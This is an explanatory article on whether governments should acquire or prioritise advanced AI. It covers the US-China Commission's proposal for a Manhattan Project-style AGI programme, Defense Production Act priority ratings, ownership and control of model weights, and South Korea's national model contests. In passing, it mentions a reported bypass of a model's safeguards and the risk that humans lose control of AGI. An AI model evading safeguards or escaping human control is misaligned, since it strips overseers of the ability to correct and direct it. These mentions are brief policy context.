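# Should governments acquire advanced AI? National programmes and the arguments over them

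## What it means for a government to acquire or prioritise advanced AI

A national AI programme is a government effort to obtain advanced artificial intelligence for the state, or to speed its development as a national priority. The best-known proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at artificial general intelligence. Private companies do nearly all the work of building the most capable systems, so a government that wants one has to buy it, fund its development, take it over or build its own. These routes give the state very different amounts of control, so arguments about national programmes are hard to follow without knowing which route the speaker means.

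### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier for most of 2023 and is far behind it now. The US government needs a practical way to decide which models qualify, because an executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary scheme that gives federal agencies early access to new frontier models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark for this purpose. A company may ask in advance whether a model it is still building is likely to count.

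Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. The Commission used that definition in 2024, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses nearly the same one. Because the definition covers all domains, a system that outperforms most programmers but cannot reliably recall facts does not meet it. There is also no agreed test for AGI, so there is no agreed way to tell when a programme to acquire it has succeeded.

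Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the term to systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. Since September 2026 the word has also had a much looser official meaning in the United States. Another executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one, and that only Congress can change the statute. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition. Tech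 Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already described hypothetical machines beyond human ability. An American document from late 2026 with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore concern ordinary software.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It is often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that training Grok 3, a later model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 4 × 10²⁶. They also estimate that one dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and they assume that a training run lasts 100 days and uses 40 per cent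 of the chips' capacity. On these figures, a run the size of GPT-4's would need roughly $280 million worth of chips, and one the size of Grok 3's about $5 billion worth. The chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, so a state can find them, ration them or direct them to a favoured user.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training them can take billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy has the model, which makes weights a target for theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models. TecAdmin's *November 2026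 AI Models* (2026) notes that the American flagship models of that month are all closed. Customers send requests to machines run by the company or its cloud partners and receive the answers, but never hold the model.

### Two aims under one name

The Commission asked for a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Racing to AGI and acquiring it are different aims, though people in the debate often treat them as the same.

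A practical test of whether a government has acquired an AI capability is whether officials could keep using the model if the company that built it objected. An ordinary customer could not, and in early 2026 this nearly became a problem for the US Department of War. Anthropic had brought its Claude models into classified government systems on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department reportedly resisted those conditions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as one over who sets the limits of use, a question that arose only because the state was using a model it did not control. To pass the test, a government needs the model's weights on machines it runs and the legal right to use them as it sees fit.

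A government prioritises AI when it makes others build it sooner than they otherwise would. It can do this by steering chips, electricity, money or skilled staff towards developers. Priority differs from encouragement because someone else usually has to wait. In the June 2026 order, the Trump administration claimed to have unleashed AI growth by slashing bureaucratic constraints. Lifting a rule lets companies go faster if they wish, but it isn't priority in the wartime sense, in which the state decides that a data centre gets its turbines before a factory does.

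A government can do either without the other. A ministry that buys a licensed copy of a finished model and runs it on its own servers without restrictions has acquired advanced AI, but it hasn't sped up development. A ministry that gives an AI company priority access to chips speeds up the development of a model that the company will own. Someone who distrusts officials with powerful AI therefore has reason to object to acquisition, while someone who thinks development is already too fast has reason to object to prioritisation, whoever ends up with the weights.

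### Forms of state involvement

The table ranks seven forms of involvement by how much control the state usually gains, though a contract with strict terms can give officials more say than a small shareholding.

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who decides on training and release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access | The company | The company | Investors and customers, the state among them |
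| Priority orders | The company | The company; the state decides whose orders suppliers fill first | Whoever places the order |
| Large contracts | The company, unless the contract transfers them | The company, within the contract's terms | The state, for the work it orders |
| Part ownership | The company | The company's management and board, on which the state may have a vote | Investors, the state among them |
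| Government-led consortium | The state, the members or both, by agreement | A joint board under government leadership | The state and the members |
| Single state-run project | The state | Officials | Taxpayers |
| Full nationalisation | The state, through the company | The state | Taxpayers, who may also owe the former owners compensation |

Most governments already buy access to advanced AI. The June 2026 order adds an unusual form of access, a voluntary 30-day window in which agencies can examine a frontier model before its public release. The order rejects licensing, and the government becomes an early user and evaluator of privately controlled models, an arrangement the Cairo Review describes as "state access without formal state control."

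In the United States, priority orders are based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials. The Commission wanted AI to receive DX, the highest rating for defence orders. Berg and Ho point out that the Manhattan Project had a similar power, under the rating AAA, and that the government invoked the Act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. They imagine it being used to speed the supply of power equipment to a giant data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a harsher use. If the government directed enough of the country's chips to one project, frontier training everywhere else would stop for lack of hardware, and the state would have a near-monopoly without taking over any company. She writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but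 that its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Under a large contract, the state pays for a result and can attach conditions, such as custody of the weights, security rules or a veto over release. Barnett and Scher mention that a government could champion a particular developer, and such a contract is one way to do it. The Cairo Review predicts that American policy will move roughly in this direction, towards a model like the defence industry, where firms stay private but depend on public money, work on classified projects and give the government priority in a crisis.

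The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is a recent precedent for part ownership, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that the president was open to partial public ownership of AI companies too. Sources define "soft" nationalisation differently. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation. In The Cairo Review, soft nationalisation means growing official authority over laboratories that stay in private hands, whether or not the government holds shares, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun.

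The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the nearest thing to a government-led consortium. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a research system under the Department of Energy that combines the national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data. Its purpose is to apply AI to science, which does not require the department to build AGI, but a programme to build AGI could use the same structure.

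The state holds the model weights under both a single state-run project and full nationalisation, but the two differ in what else it acquires. A state-run project can start from nothing or absorb the research teams of existing companies, which Barnett and Scher think it would probably need to do to prevent unauthorised development elsewhere. Under nationalisation, the state takes over the whole business, including its cloud contracts, energy deals, corporate clients and consumer products. The Cairo Review regards nationalisation as a crisis option partly for this reason.

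The ranking also obscures the fact that one party can own a model while another controls it. In a discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI laboratories, one of its co-authors made this distinction and added that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. A state that can decide whether a model is released may not care who owns the company. Someone worried about theft would care more about who holds the model's weights than about release or ownership.

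### What would count as an "AI Manhattan Project"

Politicians and officials use this phrase loosely, and Berg and Ho admit that its meaning is not entirely clear. They propose three defining features:

- The US government initiates the project.
- The project consolidates private-sector AI resources, such as compute.
- Total investment in compute reaches a share of US gross domestic product (GDP) similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

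Berg and Ho put peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $122 billion in the economy of 2025, and on Apollo at 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion. They found that the Apollo figure was in line with a simple projection of what Nvidia would earn anyway from selling AI hardware to American companies. Pooling the chips would therefore distinguish a national project more clearly than the amount spent. The Genesis Mission has the first feature but lacks the second, at least as the fact sheet presents it, because it builds on machines and data that the government already has.

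Berg and Ho deliberately leave open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on private firms. Their three features also do not specify who would own the finished model. A consortium could have all three and give the model's weights to its corporate members, in which case the government would have prioritised AI on an enormous scale without acquiring it. Barnett and Scher's "US National Project" is narrower. In it, the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development and may seek a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals before they catch up.

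### Four hard cases

None of the following is acquisition. The shareholding and the export ban can amount to prioritisation, though only in some circumstances.

A coordinating task force with no budget for building models is neither. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the creation of one such body, the Super Intelligence Force, which will not function as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

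A government that buys non-voting shares in an AI company gets a claim on its profits but no say over its models. The purchase counts as prioritising advanced AI if it gives the company new money that it uses to build sooner. If the government only buys out another investor, it is neither acquiring nor prioritising advanced AI.

A regulator that can block a release has power over a model, but it does not possess the model and can only delay it, so this power also counts as neither acquiring nor prioritising advanced AI. For example, according to The Cairo Review, the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 because of a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards.

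A ban on chip exports to a rival widens a country's lead by holding the rival back. This is neither acquiring nor prioritising advanced AI, unless the ban also frees scarce chips for developers at home. Barnett and Scher nonetheless place export controls among the early, weaker steps that could lead to a national project.

### What the systems could do in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The models' results are still uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model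 Releases on GDPx*, judged it poor at software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on a test of factual recall, but that was only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported. Cybersecurity is the clearest reason for governments to care about advanced AI. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reported. Private companies decide who may use the most sensitive of these models. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, mainly for organisations that pass its own verification.

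## The US-China Commission's recommendation and its reasons

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is an advisory body within the legislative branch. Congress created it in October 2000, around the time lawmakers were debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations with the country. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved both measures but wanted somebody to watch China and the executive branch.

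The Commission has twelve members, who serve two-year terms. The Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate and the House each choose three. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, appointed Kuiken, who had been his national security adviser. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, appointed Leland Miller, who runs the data firm China Beige Book. The commissioners study how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, and they recommend laws or administrative action. Their recommendations take effect only if Congress legislates or the executive branch acts on them.

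The commissioners' influence therefore depends on getting ideas noticed. They usually hold six hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democratic co-chair, and publish an annual report of about 800 pages. Miller told ChinaTalk that they try to look beyond immediate issues to future problems. All twelve voted for the 2024 report, which contains 32 recommendations. They marked ten as particularly significant and listed the AGI programme first among them.

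### What the Commission asked Congress to do

In less than a quarter of a page, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* recommends that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It describes AGI as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and that would also outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task."

The commission then recommended two specific actions to Congress. The first was to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with top AI firms, cloud providers, data-centre owners and other businesses, and to provide money for those contracts, so that the work would be fast and large enough for the United States to lead in AGI. The second was to direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, so that the project receives national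 priority.

The two halves of the definition describe different machines. A system that matches competent people in every domain satisfies the first half. The second half requires a system that beats the best human at every task, which is close to what most researchers call superintelligence and could take much longer to build. The people running a programme need to know which of these they are aiming for, if only to know when to stop. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March paper on Chinese AI by the Commission's researchers, repeats both halves unchanged.

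Multiyear contracting matters because a federal agency can normally commit only money that Congress has already appropriated, and Congress appropriates most of it one year at a time. A company with a one-year contract and an option to renew cannot be sure that the agency will renew. Under a multiyear contract, the agency agrees to buy several years' worth of goods or services, and it usually owes the company a cancellation payment if it pulls out. The Pentagon buys some ships and aircraft this way because suppliers are reluctant to expand a production line for a single year's order. Data centre owners have a similar problem, because the buildings take a long time to finish and owners often borrow to pay for them. A signed promise to buy five years of computing would make lenders more willing to finance a data centre.

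### How a DX rating works

The Commerce Department administers the president's priority powers under the Defense Production Act through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which has two ratings. Most rated orders carry the lower rating, DO. The Defense Department's leaders reserve the higher rating, DX, for a few programmes of the highest national priority, including ballistic missiles.

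An order with a rating moves through the system as follows:

1. The Defense Department, or a contractor working for it on a rated contract, places an order that states the rating and the required delivery date.
2. The supplier must accept the order if it normally sells the item and can deliver on time. It cannot refuse because it prefers another customer, and it cannot charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it can't meet the date, it must offer the earliest date that it can meet.
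3. The supplier checks the new order against its existing ones. If it can deliver everything on time, nobody has to wait. If it can't, DX orders come before DO orders, and DO orders come before unrated ones.
4. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, and its suppliers do likewise.
5. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier required delivery date comes first.

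Suppose a chipmaker can produce 10,000 AI chips this quarter, and three customers each want 10,000 by the end of it. A cloud company orders first, without a rating. The Air Force then places a DO order, which moves ahead of the cloud company's. Finally, a contractor for the national AGI programme places a DX order. The chipmaker must accept it, even though it has already promised the chips, and the AGI programme gets the whole quarter's output. The Air Force gets the next quarter's chips. The cloud company waits until the quarter after that, and it cannot collect damages from the chipmaker for a delay caused by the ratings. If the chipmaker could have produced 30,000 chips in time, all three customers would have received theirs and the ratings would have made no difference.

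A DX rating only decides whose orders are filled first, so the AGI programme would still have to pay for its chips. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the rating would give AI programmes "top funding and resources", but the money would have to come from the contracts, which is why the Commission's two actions belong together.

A rating also has no legal force over a foreign factory. The Commission's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. American officials could use the rating to make Nvidia send its finished chips to the AGI programme before anyone else, but not to make a plant in Taiwan produce those chips ahead of a phone company's.

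The phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is also hard to apply, because officials rate orders for approved programmes, not whole categories of goods. The Commission may have wanted the rating only for orders that serve the national project, or it may have wanted any AI company to be able to use it to buy chips, transformers or turbines. The second reading would put AI companies ahead of hospitals and car factories, and level with the makers of nuclear missiles. But it would not help one AI company get chips before another, since both would hold the same rating.

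### The evidence about China

The technology chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing. Testimony from a CSET witness, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, names Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg as co-chairs. Helberg is the commissioner who later defended the AGI proposal to the press. The chapter begins by claiming that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. It then compares the two countries on the main ingredients of AI.

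| Ingredient | Who led in 2024, in the Commission's judgement | Supporting detail |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and its partners | Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
| Compute and cloud | The United States | Three American firms held 67 per cent of the world cloud market, and China's three largest held about 8 per cent |
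| AI models | The United States | China had many government-led and nominally private efforts under way |
| Data | Neither | Each country had certain advantages |

The chapter also gives evidence that China was trying to catch up. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo beat China's best player at the board game Go, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. One estimate put state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion, and the government then raised another $47.5 billion. In 2023, China imported more chipmaking equipment than any other country. Officials planned to raise national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.

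Much of this effort had produced less than its promoters hoped. A Huawei executive claimed that the company's Ascend 910B chip trained large language models with up to 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that the improvement over Huawei's previous chip was smaller than advertised. Experts also said that a significant share of the chips were defective, which raises the cost of the ones that work. The USCC concluded that China was unlikely to catch up by itself in making high-end AI chips at scale, at least with current technology.

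This evidence shows that China has a determined industrial policy and that the United States has a large lead, but not that China is trying to build AGI. A government can spend heavily on chips because it wants better factories, better weapons or less dependence on foreign suppliers, and the commissioners attribute all of these motives to Beijing. The evidence also does not settle what the United States should do about its lead. A reader could conclude that American companies were managing well without a crash programme, or that the lead was too valuable to leave to chance.

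The chapter also describes a mixed record for Chinese state programmes. Project 596 gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and later research programmes helped produce a supercomputer that was briefly the fastest in the world. But CSET researchers found that most of the public-private funds Beijing now uses to steer money to strategic industries fall short of their goals, partly because of bureaucracy and poor management. An American programme that worked through contracts with private firms might avoid some of these faults, though officials would still have to choose the firms and judge their work.

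### How the commissioners argued for it

The commissioners explained more of their reasoning in interviews. Helberg, who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, spoke to Reuters when the report came out. He argued that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and said that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, spoke to Axios in February 2025. Kuiken said that he had proposed the idea to the other commissioners himself.

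Put together, their statements make an argument of roughly this form:

1. A country that is first to exploit a major new technology can gain power over its rivals.
2. AGI would be such a technology, and AI developers are heading towards it.
3. China is racing to build AGI, or may be closer to it than Americans realise.
4. It would be better for the American government to have AGI than for the Chinese government to have it.
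5. A national programme would get the United States there sooner than private companies would by themselves.
6. Congress should therefore establish one.

Helberg supported the third step with a factual claim about what China was doing. Kuiken instead assumed that Americans might not know, and said that they should expect China to surprise them at any time and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. His argument does not depend on evidence of Chinese intentions, because it is a rule for acting under uncertainty. It is also harder to test, because if the absence of a known Chinese AGI programme is no reason to wait, it is hard to say what discovery would justify waiting.

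The interview took place shortly after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an AI model that impressed American developers. Schriver thought the timing of the disclosure was useful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. DeepSeek's success was good evidence that Chinese engineers could come close to the frontier, but it was a company's achievement and did not show that the Chinese government had made AGI a national goal.

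Kuiken offered the fourth step when Axios asked him about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the American government had the capability, and that he would choose American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week." He accepted that people would have to confront risks along the way. His comparison is a strong reply to someone who does not mind which country gets AGI first, but it does not address the danger Axios asked about, because it matters much less who built a system if no government can control it. Schriver was not concerned about the administration's light approach to regulation. He worried more that Americans would be complacent while China surged ahead.

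The fifth step received the least argument. Helberg told Reuters that energy was a significant bottleneck in training large models, and suggested faster permits for data centres as one way for government and industry to work together. Officials could issue permits faster without a Manhattan Project. Kuiken, who had a larger role for the state in mind, told Axios that the programme would have to contract with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had used contractors. The comparison omits the wartime government's ownership of the bomb its contractors helped to build.

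### The criticism that the evidence was thin

On the day the report came out, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely argued that nothing in it supported Helberg's statement that China was racing towards AGI. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending the programme. He asked Helberg for comment and received no reply. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, but he argued that a commission proposing a militarised race should have shown its evidence. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a non-existent Soviet lead in nuclear missiles.

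Lovely also noted that China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030. He considered this an ordinary industrial ambition, not much higher than commercial forecasts for the Chinese market. A government that expected AGI by then would presumably have expected far more growth. He also pointed out technical errors by the Commission, such as its reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that has never existed.

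One reader shared Lovely's doubts about a race but found his case weak. The reader argued that a plan from 2017 was poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024, and that someone could get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. Lovely agreed that the plan was not the best guide to Chinese intentions, but replied that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a race was itself fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one. He also thought that basic mistakes should affect how seriously people took such a large proposal.

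The errors are embarrassing but barely affect the argument. The missing evidence is more serious, although it proves less than Lovely thought. The commissioners receive classified briefings and put some of what they learn into a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they could not publish. Kuiken's interview makes this less likely. If he had seen proof of a Chinese AGI programme, he would have had less need to tell his colleagues to prepare for a surprise.

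The Commission's own researchers later described China's aims in terms closer to Lovely's than to Helberg's. *Two Loops* explained that China uses the term "general AI" for systems with broad abilities across many domains. China associates the term less with rivalling human thought than with development goals such as manufacturing productivity, and favours models tailored to particular industries. But the researchers also found that Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap with the best Western language models. In the paper's main findings, they argued that widespread use of AI in factories, robotics and research could give China specialised data that American companies would struggle to match, even if American models stayed ahead on benchmarks.

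A working paper on China's stated strategy describes a contest to make the most use of AI in industry. The United States could reach AGI first and still do badly in that contest, at least for a while, if American factories were slow to adopt the technology. However, the paper cannot reveal any secret plans China has, and a broadly capable industrial model might be a step towards AGI whatever its makers call it.

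### What the recommendation left out

The Commission asked for funding but did not suggest an amount. Nor did it give any specific investment strategies, as Tong noted.

The commissioners did not choose an agency to run the programme. The contracting authority would go to "the executive branch", and the only official given a specific task is the secretary of defense, who would issue the DX rating. If the Defense Department ran the programme, it would probably concentrate on military uses and secrecy. The Department of Energy, which already runs the national laboratories, would have more reason to include civilian science. On the practical question of how to contract with the companies, Kuiken told Axios that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

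The recommendation's largest omission is ownership. It uses the word "acquiring" without specifying who would acquire what. If a company trained the model under contract and kept the weights, the government would depend on a supplier and have no AGI of its own. A contract could instead transfer the weights to the government, but companies might resist that term or charge a lot for it.

The recommendation also has no safety conditions. It does not require tests before training or release, set a point at which work should pause, or assign anyone to judge whether the system is under control. It does not mention protecting the model's weights from theft, although a race with China would be of little use if Chinese spies could copy them.

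The Commission gave less administrative detail for its proposal to build machines that surpass every human mind than for two other proposals in the same report, though congressional committees often settle such details when they write a law. The Commission asked for a task force on export controls with its own budget and staff, and specified which departments should join it and whom it should report to. It also wanted Congress to receive the relevant information on licences to export to blacklisted companies within 30 days.

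### The reports of 2025 and 2026

The following year, the Commission put a different proposal first. In USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), the commissioners asked Congress to consider a single body for economic statecraft, combining the offices responsible for export controls and sanctions. These offices are now spread across several departments, and the Commission believed that China was exploiting the gaps between them. Miller told reporters that the aim was to stop important security priorities from becoming "a throw in in a trade negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In the quoted remarks, he explained why the new body came first but did not mention the AGI programme.

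The 2025 report has 28 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners considered most important. Nine of the ten are public, and none proposes an AGI programme. The other is in a classified annex, and the public knows only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. It could renew the AGI proposal, replace it or be unrelated to it.

The commission's closest public successor to the AGI proposal concerns quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot. The commission wanted Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with the country gaining an advantage in three fields: codebreaking and encryption, drug discovery, and materials science. It also asked for new laboratories, training schemes and an institute for quantum software. Unlike the AGI proposal, this one has a deadline and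 a list of things to build.

The Commission's reasoning is almost the same as Kuiken's. It argued that the first country to build a powerful quantum computer could gain an irreversible strategic advantage, because the machine could break much of the world's encryption. For the purposes of the recommendation, it "presumes" that China is racing to build one and is probably hiding its best work. The commissioners openly called the Chinese race an assumption, which Helberg had not done in 2024. It is also easier to check whether this goal has been met, since experts can test whether a quantum computer breaks a given code.

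The 2025 recommendations on AI dealt mainly with chips. USCC proposed that Chinese customers should be able to use American chips above a certain performance level only by renting them through the cloud, so that the hardware would stay under its supplier's control. It also wanted technology that tracks the location of advanced chips after export. These measures would slow a rival and could be useful whether or not the United States had an AGI programme.

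Schriver had become chair and Kuiken vice chair by the time USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026. AI was again a main subject of the report, which includes a chapter on China's efforts to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". The commissioners made 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities. A Chinese-language summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), emphasised data security, chip exports and open-weight models. The Commission wanted independent safety assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure and national security. It also proposed a national data initiative and a ban on selling sensitive personal data to buyers under the jurisdiction of China or other foreign adversaries, even with the person's consent.

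The proposal on chip exports would require companies that sell advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs. The rule would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging. Like a DX rating, it would put one group of customers ahead of another when supplies are short. But it would favour American buyers in general rather than those working on a chosen national project, and the government would not acquire anything.

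The Commission's assessment of China had changed little. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, said that China's chip industry had made progress but still lagged behind Nvidia and AMD, and that the gap in computing power remained significant. The Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese companies had gained remote access to Nvidia hardware through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commission attributed the gap mainly to American export restrictions, which helps explain why it kept returning to them.

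Radio Free Asia did not mention an AGI programme, but it described only some of the 30 recommendations. Even if the full list omitted the programme, that would not mean the Commission had withdrawn its earlier recommendation, because it takes up new subjects every year and its old advice stands without being repeated. Kuiken, who first proposed the idea to his colleagues, now helps lead the Commission.

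## What advisers outside the United States recommend

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. Few other governments expect to overtake them, yet several are spending public money on AI of their own. They usually call the aim sovereign AI, the ability to build or run important AI systems without depending on foreign firms or governments. A country pursuing it may want a frontier model, a domestic model good enough for public services, or only the computing capacity that its companies and researchers need, which is far cheaper than a frontier model.

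### Why a country that won't lead might still pay

One reason is fear of losing access to foreign AI. In August 2026, South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, warned that countries were starting to use export controls on AI for their own benefit, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. He argued that this made a strong domestic model more important for national security and economic sovereignty. Koreans had a specific example in Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic previewed in April. Six months later, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted to the National Assembly that Korea still had no access to it.

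Another reason is that if AI does a growing share of a country's work and foreign companies own the models, much of the profit goes abroad. The UK government gave this reason when it announced its first investments in AI start-ups, which it hoped would keep "the economic rewards of AI" in Britain.

Governments also want to influence how the technology develops. The British government wrote in its one-year update to the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* that it could not wait for others to "shape and own" technologies that would define the country's economy and society. A government without an AI industry can still regulate what companies sell in its territory, but it has less influence over how they train their models.

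These reasons don't all justify the same programme. A government that only fears being cut off could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, which takes chips and engineers but no national developer. One that wants a share of the profits needs to own part of a successful company, wherever the models run. One that wants influence can gain it through expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests American companies' models before their release.

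### South Korea's bid for the frontier

South Korea's programme is the most ambitious of those described here. In June 2025, its science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The model was meant to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In August, the ministry chose five teams and offered them shared datasets worth about 10 billion won and broadcast video worth another 20 billion, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages and concentrate its support on the last two.

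The judges cared about independence from foreign technology as well as performance. In January 2026, Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's best-known internet companies, was eliminated amid allegations that it had used foreign technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). In the second round, in August, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25. Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined after the first cut, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31), but it came last overall and was eliminated. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, while the ministry defended its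 weighting.

The ministry pointed out that the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world had narrowed from 19 index points to 16. But the best Korean model was Motif's, and Upstage, the highest scorer still in the contest, was 26 points behind the world's best. These figures imply a top score of 63, so Motif reached about 75 per cent of it and Upstage about 59 per cent. Both are well short of the ministry's 95 per cent, though index points are only a rough measure of ability and the ministry may have meant something else by that figure.

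On the day it announced the results, the ministry was already considering a major restructuring because of the gap, Money Today (2026) reported. In October, Ryu announced a second programme to run alongside the first. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, and participating companies would have to match it with private money. Ryu wanted a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

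Bae told the Assembly on 23 October that he had first planned to give the programme's work to the contest's two finalists. But the contest provided about 1,000 chips per company and the new programme would provide at least 10,000, so he expected accusations of favouritism. The ministry decided to hold an open competition and to take shares instead of awarding grants, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026).

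| | National foundation models | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2025 | March 2027, if the timetable holds |
| Current goal | Models for particular industries and public services | A model that can compete with the best Chinese open-weight models |
| Size of model | 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) | 2 trillion to about 10 trillion parameters |
| Chips from the state | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s per company | 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips |
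| Form of support | Chips and data | Shares, matched by private investment |

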